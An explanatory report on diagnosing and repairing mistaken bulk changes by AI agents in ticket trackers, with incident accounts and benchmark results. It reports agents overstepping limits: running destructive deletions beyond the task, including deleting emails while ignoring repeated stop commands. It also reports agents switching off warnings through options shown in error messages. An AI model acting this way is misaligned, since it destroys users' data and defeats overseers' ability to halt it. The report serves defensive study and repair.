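# Diagnosing and repairing mistaken bulk changes by AI agents in ticketing and operational systems

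## Delegated agents, tickets and the records they leave

A ticket is one record of work in an issue tracker or a service desk, such as a bug to fix, a customer's complaint or a request for a new employee's laptop. Jira, a widely used tracker from Atlassian, calls it a work item, while GitHub and Linear call it an issue. Each ticket has fields such as status, priority and assignee, and usually a thread of comments.

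People have long changed tickets by hand or with scripts that do the same thing on every run. They can now also ask a delegated agent, an AI system that carries out a person's request by calling other software, with permissions that the person or an administrator gave it. The agent's language model has to work out from a request in ordinary language which tickets it covers and what to do with them. If the model gets this wrong, the result can be a mistaken bulk change, in which the agent makes the same kind of change to many tickets in one operation or one rapid series. The tracker often lists all of these changes under the name of the person who made the request.

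Someone then has to stop the agent and separate its changes from the person's own, a task called attribution. They also have to find which of the agent's changes were wrong, since some were probably right. The repair requires selective undo, which removes the effects of some past changes while keeping the others made before, between and after them. The usual tool is a compensating action, a new action that cancels the effect of an earlier one, such as reopening a closed ticket. Compensating actions can't reverse every effect; reopening a ticket, for example, does not recall the email that told a customer the matter was closed.

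### From a request to a recorded change

Suppose an engineer types "close the tickets about the old login page" into an assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT. She first has to connect the assistant to the tracker. Atlassian set out the steps in early 2026, when it made its connector for outside AI tools generally available: the user picks the connector in the assistant's gallery, consents to a list of scopes (kinds of access) and signs in with her Atlassian account. The connector uses MCP, the Model Context Protocol, a common standard by which agents call the functions of other software. After the sign-in the assistant holds a token, a string of characters that stands in for her login. Her request then takes this route:

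1. The agent's software sends the prompt to the language model, along with a description of each available tool: its name, what it does and what inputs it takes.
2. The model generates a plan. Here it might be to search for open tickets that mention the old login page and then close each one. A loose phrase becomes an exact search at this point, and the engineer may never see the search terms.
3. The model writes a tool call, a structured message with the name of a tool and its inputs: change status, ticket WEB-212, new status "Closed". Forty tickets can mean forty calls, or a single call if the connector has a bulk function.
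4. The connector turns the call into a request to the tracker's API (application programming interface), the entrance for other programs, and attaches the engineer's credentials.
5. The tracker looks up the account behind those credentials and checks whether that account may close that ticket.
6. If it may, the tracker writes the new status to its database and adds a line to the item history, the list of changes on that one ticket, with old value, new value, time and acting account.

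The acting account is the account under which a system carries out and records a change, regardless of who or what decided on it. The check in step 5 concerns only that account. As Atlassian said in the same announcement, an AI client can see and change only what the user could. This keeps the agent out of projects that are closed to her, but it doesn't stop the agent from closing tickets that she was allowed to close and never meant to. If she has rights over a whole project, the check passes for every ticket in it.

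A single prompt can change many tickets even when nothing goes wrong. One of Atlassian's sample prompts for developers, meant for the end of the day, tells the agent to go through every ticket the developer touched, log the time spent, move the ones that are "ready" to "In Review" or "Done", and post a comment on each. When a developer uses this prompt, the model judges which tickets are ready.

A change recorded in the item history usually has knock-on effects, which are further changes or messages that it sets off. An automation rule may close the sub-tasks, the tracker may email everyone who follows the ticket, or another system may update its copy. In a tutorial from the code-hosting company GitLab, a proposed code change that carries a Jira ticket's key appears on that ticket, and GitLab automatically posts a comment there. Atlassian has described a longer chain among its own Jira engineers.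 A daily job creates or updates a ticket for every stale feature flag, a switch left in the code after a feature has gone out to customers. An engineer reviews the ticket and changes its status, which triggers a workflow that prompts an agent to prepare the cleaned-up code for review. Atlassian credits this system with more than 500 merged code changes in 70 days. In a project with this set-up, a wrong status change on 300 tickets could start 300 agent runs.

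A person does not always type the first prompt, either. A background agent is a delegated agent that runs without anyone watching, whether on a schedule, in response to a trigger or during a long task. Linear's *Introducing Loops* (2026) announced a feature of this kind in July. The user describes a recurring job in plain language and chooses whether a schedule or an event starts it. Atlassian describes engineering teams that supervise many such agents, which automation rules and workflow transitions invoke "across dozens of work items at once".

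### How common these agents are

Most of the available figures come from vendors, which have an incentive to publish large ones. In October, Atlassian (2026) reported that its MCP connector had nearly 2 million monthly users and handled more than 15 million tool calls a day, fifteen times the number six months earlier. Earlier in the year, when the connector handled about 5 million calls a day, Atlassian reported that nearly a third of calls were writes and that 44% of users were outside software teams. If the share of writes has held, agents now make roughly 5 million writes a day through this connector, across Jira, the document tool Confluence and other products.

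Linear's *AI usage patterns in software teams* (2026) has the clearest data on tickets alone. In the week of 3 August 2026, agents and MCP clients created 2.435 million issues in Linear, while people and other integrations created 2.481 million. Agents and MCP clients had created 52,000 in the matching week a year earlier. The data cover only Linear's paying customers and count only the creation of issues. Neither company's figures include how many tickets agents close or edit in bulk, or how many of those changes were mistakes.

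A rough check independent of the vendors is available for code, but not for tickets. In a sample of the 1,805 most recent public pull requests (proposed code changes) on GitHub, Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) found a visible sign of an agent on 21%. This figure excludes agents that leave no visible sign.

### Whose name goes on the change

Three kinds of acting account are in common use, and the choice between them largely settles how hard a later investigation will be.

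Many agents act through **the person's own account**, which is Jira's default according to Atlassian's *AI agent guardrails and safety in Jira*. The sign-in usually runs through OAuth, a standard way for a user to let one program act in another without handing over a password. This is quick to set up and has a safety advantage, since the agent can never do more than its user. But the item history then shows the user's name on both her own changes and the agent's. The two kinds of work overlap in practice. According to Atlassian's *shareholder letter q4fy26*, which covers the quarter to June 2026, 98% of MCP users were also active in Jira's ordinary interface in the same month. Atlassian presents this as good news about people and agents working side by side, but it makes their work harder to tell apart afterwards.

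**A shared service account** doesn't belong to any one person. An administrator creates it, issues an API token for it and puts the token into the agent's software, which several people may then use. Changes made by this account are recorded separately from changes people make by hand, but the record doesn't show who requested them. Atlassian warns in its support pages that with this kind of token the audit log shows actions by the token's account "rather than individual end users", and that separate entries for each user may not exist. If an old import script uses the same account, its changes are mixed in with the agent's.

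The third option is **an account that belongs to the agent**, with its own name and permissions. Atlassian is moving in this direction. In October it announced separate identities for its own and other companies' agents, so that administrators can see which agents are active, what they can reach and who owns them. Dotson (2026), in *Atlassian lays groundwork for humans and AI agents to work*, adds that administrators assign the identity along with its authority and scope. However, the scheme still lets an agent "Run as User", so the older arrangement will be around for some time. An agent's name on a history entry also doesn't show which of its runs made the change, so the entry needs a run ID, an identifier attached to every change made in one agent session.

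### The records an incident leaves

Most people open the item history first, and it is the best source for repair because it holds the old value, such as whether WEB-212 was "In progress" or "Blocked" before it closed. It normally has no field for a reason or a prompt. Each history covers only one ticket, so the record of an incident across 600 tickets is spread over 600 histories, and deleting a ticket usually deletes its history too.

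The audit log, the organisation-wide record of events that a system keeps for administrators, can show things that no ticket does. For Rovo, Atlassian's own AI assistant, the log records chats started and agents created, updated or deleted, according to Atlassian's *Monitor Rovo using insights*. These entries help establish which agents existed on the day of a change. But according to *Enhance Audit Logs*, a feature request on Atlassian's public tracker, the log listed the tools an MCP client invoked but not the OAuth connection that let the client in. *MCP Server*, another request there, requested dashboards because administrators had to filter or export the log by hand to learn about usage. Atlassian may have acted on either request since.

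A tool-call log records each request that an agent made to another system, and either the agent's software or the connector can keep it. It is the most direct evidence that a change came from an agent, because a person clicking in a browser makes no tool calls. Sometimes it is part of the audit log. Atlassian's *MCP tool invocations now in audit logs* describes an entry for each call, with the tool, the action and the user. An organisation may not have these entries. Defra, the British environment ministry, tells teams in its guidance *Atlassian Rovo (Remote) MCP Server* to use Atlassian Guard Premium to get them. It warns that without Guard Premium, an agent's activity looks like ordinary API requests and is hard to tell from a person's.

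Even a full tool-call log covers only what the agent asked for. The effects that a call later triggers inside the tracker leave traces elsewhere. The log may also omit failed calls. Under Atlassian's announcement of the connector, a customer asked whether the log would include unsuccessful attempts, and nobody in the thread answered him.

The session transcript is the agent's record of its instructions, messages, tool calls and results. Of the four records, only the transcript is likely to hold the original request and the steps between "old login page" and a list of forty tickets. It is also the easiest to lose, since it may exist only in a chat window or on one developer's laptop. Atlassian has begun to show agent sessions inside Jira, but its guide to guardrails still offered a waiting list for tracking sessions that run on a user's own machine. The transcript needs some caution as evidence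 because, although its tool calls and results are data, the agent's closing message ("I closed the stale tickets and left the active ones open") is model-generated text that can be wrong.

### A constructed example: Maya and the stale tickets

Detailed first-hand accounts of this kind of incident in a ticketing system are scarce. The following example is invented, including its people and numbers.

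Maya asks an agent connected under her account to "clean up stale tickets", and it closes 600 of them in ten minutes. During those ten minutes, Maya closes 14 tickets herself, 10 through the tracker's bulk-edit screen and 4 one at a time. Meanwhile, a second agent under her account is working on a different job and changes the priority of 150 tickets, as intended. Two hours later, someone notices that the first agent closed tickets it should have left open.

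| Who or what made the change | Change | Number | Name in the item history |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | Closed tickets | 600 | Maya |
| Maya, bulk-edit screen | Closed tickets | 10 | Maya |
| Maya, one at a time | Closed tickets | 4 | Maya |
| Second agent | Changed priority | 150 | Maya |

The ticket histories therefore list 614 closures and 764 total changes under Maya's name. Reversing all the changes would undo the second agent's work. Reversing only the closures would reopen the 14 tickets she meant to close, and speed alone can't identify those, because she closed 10 of them almost simultaneously from the bulk-edit screen. Some of the 600 tickets the agent closed were stale, but nobody yet knows how many. The rest of the team has also had two hours to comment on tickets, reassign them or reopen a few, so restoring everything to its state before the first closure would erase their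 work too.

The other records are Maya's best hope. If the connector logged its tool calls, the log should contain the first agent's 600 closures and the second agent's 150 priority changes, but none of her own 14. If her software kept the first agent's transcript, it should show how the agent got from "stale" to a list of 600 tickets.

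## How a broad cleanup request becomes hundreds of wrong changes

Maya's request in the example, "clean up stale tickets", leaves a gap for the agent to fill. Trackers don't usually record whether anyone still needs a ticket, so the language model has to swap "stale" for something it can search for. From there a mistake can grow in four steps:

1. A measurable stand-in replaces the vague word. "Stale" becomes "no update in 90 days", or "duplicate" becomes "has the same title".
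2. The agent applies the stand-in to more than the person had in mind, such as every project her account can reach.
3. The agent repeats the same action on every match, within seconds or minutes.
4. Nothing interrupts it. Perhaps nobody has to approve the list and no limit caps the number of changes, or the person who notices can't halt the agent in time.

### A date in place of a judgement

A stand-in can go wrong without any AI. In January 2025, Next.js, a popular framework for building websites, had 3,109 open issues on GitHub. Hernanz (2026), in *How we closed 1,500 GitHub issues in one month*, describes an automatic rule that the maintainers added that month. The rule labeled an issue "stale" after two years without activity, which the maintainers later cut to 18 months, and closed it if a grace period then ran out. By 10 August 2026, the number of open issues had fallen to 2,244, a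 drop Hernanz attributes partly to the rule.

But the rule also closed some reports that the maintainers should have kept. Hernanz calls inactivity "a poor stand-in for relevance". An issue that nobody has touched for two years may describe a bug that someone has since fixed, a version that the project no longer supports, or a real bug that nobody has fixed yet. The date of the last comment doesn't show which. Hernanz gives no count of the wrong closures. The maintainers now research each issue and review the evidence before they close it, and this process accounts for most of the 1,462 closures in the weeks up to 4 September 2026.

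The Next.js rule was mild compared with what an agent might do. The maintainers chose a long threshold themselves and gave people a grace period to object. An agent picks its threshold during the run. It may choose 30 days, and the person who requested the cleanup may learn this only afterwards, if at all.

Even a sensible stand-in for "obsolete" can produce mostly wrong changes when few tickets are obsolete. In an invented project with 2,000 open tickets, of which 200 are obsolete and 1,800 are live, suppose the condition "no update in 90 days" matches 90% of the obsolete tickets (180) and 20% of the live ones (360). If an agent closes all 540 matches, two thirds of the closures are mistakes, because live tickets outnumber obsolete ones nine to one. In a neglected project of the same size, with 1,000 obsolete tickets, the condition would match 900 obsolete tickets and 200 live ones at the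 same rates, so only 18% of the closures would be wrong. A rule that worked well in a neglected project can therefore do a lot of harm in a busy one.

### Cleanups that reached past their target

A cleanup can also go wrong when the person has described the target well. On 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev, founder of the course platform DataTalks.Club, asked an agent to remove some duplicates and lost the platform's whole production system. He described the loss in March, writing as alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

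Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a different website to Amazon's cloud. He managed both projects with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes servers, databases and networks from a written description. He had combined them in one Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although Claude had advised him to keep them apart. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a state file, which Grigorev had left on his old computer. Without that file, Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began to build a second copy. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, cancelled the command partway, and asked the agent to identify the new ones and delete only those.

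The agent started deleting the duplicates through Amazon's command-line tool. Meanwhile, Grigorev fetched the old Terraform folder, which included its state file, and pointed the agent to it for comparison. He didn't notice that the agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the entire course platform. The agent then had trouble deleting the duplicates piecemeal and switched to `terraform destroy`, a command that deletes everything in the state file. It told Grigorev this would be "cleaner and simpler". He still assumed that Terraform would remove only the duplicates, so this seemed logical to him and he let the command run.

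The command deleted the database, the network, the server cluster and the load balancers, along with the automatic snapshots that Grigorev had counted on as backups. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, and one of its tables had 1,943,200 rows. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his console and restored the database from it 24 hours after the deletion.

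Grigorev lost the production system because the agent swapped the state file and then moved from deleting particular resources to running a command that deleted everything on a list. Fortune (2026) attributed the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. The trouble did start there, but Grigorev had already caught that mistake when he asked for the cleanup. The same thing could happen in a tracker if an agent begins with forty ticket keys and then, to save time, calls a bulk function on "all results of this filter", which may match far more than those forty tickets.

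In a case from September 2026, an agent's cleanup followed links outside the folder it was meant to clear. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, a developer asked Claude Code to make eleven repairs to software for analysing historical stock-options data. He told it to work on copies and leave the live files alone. Ten repairs went smoothly. The eleventh required a fresh test copy, so the agent began clearing out the old one. The old copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but point to another location, in this case the developer's live files. A Czech report, Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, adds that the agent wrote its own Python deletion script. The script had a safeguard against following symbolic links, a similar kind of pointer, but not junctions.

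The script deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds. Only 7,332 of them belonged to the old test copy, and the other 48,218, or 87%, were live files. It also deleted most of the local Git repository, which held the project's version history, so Git could still list 7,221 file paths but couldn't recover the files' contents. The agent itself reported the damage to the developer. The account is detailed and its numbers add up, but all the coverage relies on one person's Reddit post, which is no longer online. TechRadar's earlier report, *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, says only that Claude Code "allegedly" deleted the files.

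A ticket in a tracker can link to sub-tasks, duplicates and a parent item in another team's project. An agent that closes "everything under" a ticket could follow these links into another project without any change to its instructions.

Several smaller reports from the past year involve a wrong path to a folder or a database:

- In December 2025 Willison (2025) quoted a delete command from Claude Code that named three project folders and then `~/`, which is shorthand for the user's whole home directory.
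- In July 2026 Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), explained a handful of deletions by GPT-5.6. The model had tried to turn the variable that holds the location of the home directory into a temporary folder, and then deleted the home directory by mistake. This happened most often when users gave the agent full access and ran it without a sandbox, an enclosure that limits which files a program can reach.
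- Claude Opus 5 took a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*.
- Prisma, which makes database software, tells of a request for a single new field that ended with 87 dropped tables, because a settings file pointed at the production database.

In each case, the command worked as written but ran in the wrong place. Clearer requests would probably not have helped, since the users hadn't been vague about which files or tables they cared about.

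### An inbox cleanup that ran past four messages

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected the AI agent OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to check the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". According to TechBriefly (2026), the agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. On her main inbox it deleted more than 200 emails without her approval.

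Yue says the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction (her explanation and screenshot are reproduced in Willison, 2026). A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets too long, the agent's software replaces the older part with a shorter version that can leave things out. According to Yue, compaction removed her original instruction.

The screenshot shows the agent's next commands, with comments. One comment describes a "nuclear option" of trashing everything in the inbox older than 15 February, except emails already on a list to keep. The agent was using a date to decide what was no longer needed, as in the Next.js rule. Another comment reads "Keep looping until we clear everything old". At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01, to stop at 6:02, and to stop again in capitals at 6:03, but it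 kept issuing commands. She couldn't halt it from her phone, so she ran to the computer.

The lost instruction would explain why the agent didn't wait for Yue, but it is less certain why it went on to delete so much. Another user suggested that her standing instructions had told the agent to be proactive. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she replied that she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find beforehand, but that she might have missed one and hadn't figured this part out yet.

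The test inbox gave Yue false confidence because it was too small to trigger compaction. A trial on 20 tickets has the same weakness. It can show whether the agent's idea of "stale" is reasonable, but not whether the agent will retain an instruction to ask first throughout a session that covers 6,000 tickets.

A confirmation prompt outside the conversation would not depend on the model's memory, but it can still fail. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission prompts. Most of those approvals may well be right, but someone who has approved dozens of harmless requests is unlikely to read the next list of 600 tickets line by line. Grigorev saw the agent's message about `terraform destroy` before the command ran and had no objection. Warnings aimed at the agent can also fail. Prisma points out that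 when a warning blocks an unattended run, the tool's error message often includes the option that turns the warning off, and the agent then uses it.

### Reports from ticketing systems

The closest thing to a first-hand case in a tracker is a question that a Jira user posted on Atlassian's community forum on 18 March 2026. In *RovoAI “Create Jira work items” canceled, but it deleted all same‑day items*, Jadhav (2026) describes a teammate who wanted the Rovo assistant to summarise a Confluence page but picked "Create Jira work items" by accident. Rovo created the items, and the teammate clicked "No" at a prompt to continue. Rovo then deleted those items and, according to Jadhav, also appeared to delete other items from the same day, which belonged to several teams in the same project.

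If this is accurate, it would fit the same pattern. The cleanup may have selected "items created in this project today" instead of "items created by this request", though this is a guess. The report itself is unconfirmed. Jadhav was passing on a colleague's experience and did not say how many items were deleted. The only reply came from another user, who found the behaviour odd and recommended a support ticket so that Atlassian could check its logs. Atlassian did not answer in the thread. A person or an automation rule that deleted items on the same day could have left the same impression.

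A better-known story has even less evidence behind it. An AI agent closes 400 Jira issues in three minutes, and only about 30 of them were stale. People often repeat this as a real incident, but it comes from *When an AI coding agent closes 400 Jira issues by mistake* (2026), published by Rewind, which sells backup software for Jira. The article names no company, calls the story a "scenario" and recommends it as a tabletop exercise, in which a team talks through its response to an imagined emergency. Its details are also inconsistent, since the agent scans twelve projects at the start of the article but has access to three by the end. The story is a reasonable illustration of what could happen and may be worth rehearsing, but it isn't evidence that such an incident has happened.

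Public first-hand accounts from service desks and customer databases are even harder to find. The well-known business losses come from databases. They include the production database of PocketOS, a car-rental software company, and the records that an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted in 2025. One likely reason is that a company can quietly reopen a wrongly closed ticket, while customers notice when a whole service goes down. The shortage of published cases is therefore weak evidence that such mistakes are rare in trackers.

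### Why the incident counts give no rate

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without any attacker. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found 698 cases between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI system took covert, deceptive or unrequested actions.

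Neither number measures how often agents make mistakes, because nobody has counted the total number of agent runs. The 188 cases could be a tiny share of all agent activity, given that Atlassian's connector alone handles millions of calls each day. They could also be a small sample of a common problem, because only cases that become known can be listed, and a company that reopens 300 tickets has little reason to publicize the mistake. The two counts also measure different things, since a chatbot that misleads a user could count as deceptive without changing any records.

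Cyera, a security vendor, sells tools for controlling AI agents, so it has an interest in reporting a high number. Its cases may still be accurate, but the number is best read only as proof that such damage occurs.

### Tests with vague instructions

Controlled tests can measure how often agents make these mistakes, at least on artificial tasks. Ji and colleagues built a benchmark called UnderSpecBench from 69 routine jobs in software operations, such as closing issues, reassigning a stale issue and removing a stale issue from a sprint (a short, planned period of work). For each job, they wrote 32 versions of the instruction and kept the surroundings and the correct action the same. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how exactly they named the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread through a shared or production system. After each run, a program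 compared the state of the system with a list of what the agent should have changed and left alone. The agents ran without asking anyone for confirmation.

The team tested five combinations of agent software and model. Depending on the combination, the agent changed something it shouldn't have or went further than the job required in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted. The paper's abstract gives this range for "runs" in general, but the range excludes runs in which the agent took no action. With those included, it is 27.0% to 46.3%.

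Vague targets caused the most damage. The results below cover only runs in which the agent acted, pooled across all five combinations. The rows overlap because an agent could both act on the wrong object and go too far in the same run.

| Result | Target named exactly | Target most vague |
|---|---|---|
| Right change and nothing else | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| Changed a wrong object | 9.6% | 75.1% |
| Went wider or was more destructive than needed | 31.4% | 87.0% |

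Vague wording about the action mattered less than vague wording about the target. The share of fully correct runs fell from 50.9% with the clearest wording to 29.4% with the vaguest. The agents were almost as likely to act when a mistake would spread (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). By these results, "Clean up stale tickets" is a bad prompt because its target is vague, even though the action is fairly clear.

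Agents went too far in 14.4% of runs involving issues and project boards, the lowest figure of nine areas, compared with 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring. But that low figure probably isn't a good guide to bulk cleanups. Ji and colleagues describe the jobs in the low-scoring areas as changes to a single, bounded resource. Those jobs don't test what happens when an agent draws up its own list of 600 tickets and works through it.

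*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a scenario closer to a real cleanup, in which a user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two of the files are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth, `.env.old`, looks outdated but holds the only copy of the production passwords. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest. Three of the four agent products in the example deleted the passwords. An agent could make the same mistake with a ticket that nobody has updated for months, by assuming that it is no longer needed because it looks old.

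The full benchmark has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. In a smaller set of 76 scenarios, Claude Code received each request twice, once with a statement of what it was allowed to touch and once without. Removing the statement raised the share of runs with out-of-scope actions by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points, depending on the model. For one model, the share rose from zero to 17.1%. In the full benchmark, where the scenarios also varied in other ways, the increase for that model was only 2.6 points. Stating the limits of a task helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

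The software around the model made a bigger difference. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, took out-of-scope actions in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and in 1.1% inside OpenHands, which stops to ask before it continues. OpenHands also completed more of its tasks, 74.8% compared with 69.9% for Claude Code, although the OpenHands figures leave out runs that timed out. For an organisation that connects an agent to its tracker, the choice and settings of the agent software may matter at least as much as the choice of model.

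Neither study measures how often agents fail in everyday work. Qu and colleagues kept only scenarios in which a careless agent would do more damage than a careful one, so failures were more likely than with an average request. Their automatic scoring was also somewhat strict. When a person checked a sample of 50 runs, about a quarter of the flagged ones were false alarms. Ji and colleagues' study is also limited by its models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-V4, which are smaller or older than the strongest models of October 2026.

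For newer models, most of the evidence comes from the developers. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, its flagship since September 2026, as "significantly less likely" than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including data loss and excessive access. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* cites the model's system card, OpenAI's safety report, which found that Astra set off about half as many high-severity warnings of misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Those warnings are a broad measure, not a count of wrong deletions. Anthropic reported a substantial drop in reckless and destructive actions from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8. In June 2026 it wrote that its more powerful Mythos 5 still sometimes takes such actions in service of a user's goals.

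These are companies' assessments of their own products, but they agree, and newer models are probably better at this. The total number of mistakes can still rise if agents do more tasks. If the share of harmful calls had halved while traffic through Atlassian's connector grew fifteenfold, there would still have been more than seven times as many harmful calls.

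## How agents running at the same time damage each other's work

Maya's first agent misjudged which tickets were stale. Agents can also damage tickets without misjudging anything, if two work on the same records at once, or if one conflicts with an automation rule or its own earlier request. Each change looks reasonable by itself, and only the order of events explains the wrong result.

Database designers have dealt with such collisions for decades. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that AI agents make them more likely because, although a tool call takes milliseconds, the model may think for seconds or minutes between reading a record and changing it, and other agents can change the record in the meantime. Most of the evidence comes from simulations and test systems.

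### Lost updates and version checks

In a lost update, two agents read the same version of a record, and the later write erases the earlier one. Suppose two agents both add to the description of a ticket:

| Time | Agent A | Agent B | Description afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Reads the ticket | | "Login fails" |
| 10:00:05 | | Reads the ticket | "Login fails" |
| 10:00:40 | Writes the old text plus steps to reproduce the bug | | "Login fails", steps |
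| 10:01:10 | | Writes the old text plus the customer's name | "Login fails", customer's name |

Agent B overwrote the steps without having seen them, and neither agent received an error. Agents that change different fields, such as status and priority, usually don't overwrite each other's work as long as the connector sends only the field that changed. The risk is greatest in fields that an agent rewrites as a whole, such as a long description. The item history should still hold the overwritten text.

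The usual defence is a version check. Each ticket has a version number that rises with every change, and an agent sends its edit on the condition that the ticket is still at the version it read. Suppose agents A and B both read version 7. If A saves first, its edit creates version 8. The tracker then rejects B's edit, and B has to read the ticket again. *S-Bus* (2026) defines the race as two agents reading a record at version *v* and both saving changes against *v* without rereading the record after the first save.

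A version check works only if the tracker's API offers it and the connector uses it. Even then, agent B can defeat the check by accident if it responds to the rejection by fetching the new version number and resending its old text. The check then passes, and the steps are lost.

### Actions based on outdated reads

An agent can also act on information that has changed since the agent read it. If Maya's first agent fetched its list of 600 tickets only once, at the start, it closed the last of them using information that was almost ten minutes old, and a customer could have replied in that time.

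*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records a collision of this kind on a test cluster running Kubernetes, a system that manages software across servers. A faulty update had left three services on a bad image, the packaged version of a program that a server runs. Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to prepare a canary (a trial copy that later takes a small share of real traffic) for one of them, geo.

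| Seconds from start | Event |
|---|---|
| Before 4.5 | Agent A lists the services and finds three on the bad image |
| 4.5 | Agent B reads geo's image, which is still the bad one |
| 6.1 | Agent B creates the canary with that image |
| 8.2 | Agent A repairs the three services on its list |

Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the bad image. Agent A's final check listed the canary, but the agent judged it to be outside its task. Running the agents one after the other, in either order, would have left the canary with the good image.

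The two agents never wrote to the same object, so giving each agent its own set of records to change would not have helped. A version check on the record being written would also have missed the problem, because the canary was new and had no earlier version. The software would have had to check everything agent B had read, including geo's image.

Lyu and colleagues ran ten pairs of tasks ten times each. Half of the pairs came from a simulated office with a customer database and project management. Without coordination, the final state was correct in 13% of trials. The team designed the pairs to conflict, so this figure does not measure how often agents conflict in ordinary work.

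An agent can also act on an outdated comment. tianpan.co's *The Pull Request Your Coding Agent Opened That Closed a Real One* describes a coding agent that inferred from a six-month-old reply that its own work replaced pull request 1247. That pull request was still active and had 72 review comments from one engineer. The agent wrote "Closes #1247" in the description of its new pull request, so merging it closed the older one. The engineer found out the next day.

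The article names no company or repository, so it is better read as an illustration than as a documented incident. The scenario also requires a workflow added to the repository, as tianpan.co acknowledges, because GitHub's own closing keywords close issues, not pull requests. The risk to tickets is more direct because "Closes #42" in a merged pull request will close issue 42 without that workflow. The article recommends removing closing keywords from an agent's text unless a person has confirmed the target, and refusing to close anything that people have reviewed in the past seven days.

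A deployment at LaunchDarkly, which makes software for managing feature flags, has to handle a similar gap between searching for a ticket and creating one. Three agents take an alert from the monitoring system to a proposed code fix, handing work to each other through Jira tickets. Salem (2026) explains in *Stories from the Factory Floor* that when two alerts report the same failure, the search for an existing ticket can find nothing for either alert because neither ticket has been created yet.

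The team identifies each failure by a key built from its stable parts, such as the service, the environment and the error text without its changeable details. Two alerts about the same failure should get the same key. The agents check the key before they open a ticket, when they review the plan, and before they open a pull request. If a second ticket is opened anyway, the later checks can still stop it from leading to a second fix. Salem, an engineer on the team, gives no figures for duplicates before or after the change.

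### Locks and claims

With a lock, an agent reserves a record before reading or changing it, and other agents have to wait. This prevents both lost updates and outdated reads, but it can be slow. It can also cause a deadlock, in which two agents each hold a record the other needs and one has to give up and start again. Agents are prone to deadlocks because they read widely. For example, an agent that lists a whole project before it starts may reserve every ticket in it.

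Lyu and colleagues compared several methods on their ten clashing pairs. The speeds and costs are relative to running the two agents one after the other.

| Method | Speed | Model usage (tokens) | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5× | About the same | Correct in 13% of trials |
| Locks | 1.04× | Higher | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Version checks on everything read | 0.93× | 1.83× | 0.95 restarts per trial |
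| CoAgent | 1.4× | 1.15× | An agent misjudged a warning in 5% of trials |

CoAgent notifies an agent when something it has read changes, and the agent then decides which parts of its work to redo. CoAgent can also undo misplaced writes. The results are promising, but they come from the system's designers, who also chose the tasks. Locks and version checks would also add less overhead where agents rarely touch the same records.

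Running the agents one at a time is probably the best choice for a ticket cleanup. It needs no special software, and finishing a few minutes later rarely matters. People may still edit tickets during the run, so each agent should reread a ticket just before changing it.

Trackers seldom offer true locks to outside agents, but a team can imitate one with a claim. The agent assigns the ticket to itself or fills in a "claimed by" field, and other agents skip claimed tickets. Writing the claim also requires a version check, because otherwise two agents could both read an empty field and both fill it in. The claim needs an expiry time in case the agent crashes. But a slow agent may still write to a ticket after its own claim has expired and another agent has claimed the ticket. People and automation rules may also ignore claims.

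### Duplicates from retries

A single agent can collide with its own earlier request:

1. At 10:00:00 the agent sends a request to create a ticket.
2. At 10:00:01 the tracker creates WEB-501, but the reply gets lost on the way back.
3. At 10:00:30 the agent's software stops waiting and reports a timeout.
4. At 10:00:31 the agent sends the request again, and the tracker creates WEB-502.

A careful agent would search for the ticket before step 4. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested whether agents do this, using nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in 25,930 runs against six simulated services. One was a ticket service that added a new ticket or comment every time a request to create one succeeded. Li injected faults into the requests and counted the actual effects in a ledger that the agents couldn't see.

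| What happened to the original request | Runs with a duplicate, six strongest models |
|---|---|
| It succeeded, but the reply got lost | 0.5% |
| It was still in progress and succeeded later | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

These models almost always checked before retrying, which solved the lost-reply problem. Two weaker models still made duplicates in 18% of those runs. When the original request was just slow, even a careful check found nothing. In the example, the agent might search at 10:00:35, find no ticket and retry at 10:00:40, and then the original request could go through at 10:01:30. If the network delivers a request twice, there is no error, so the agent has no reason to check.

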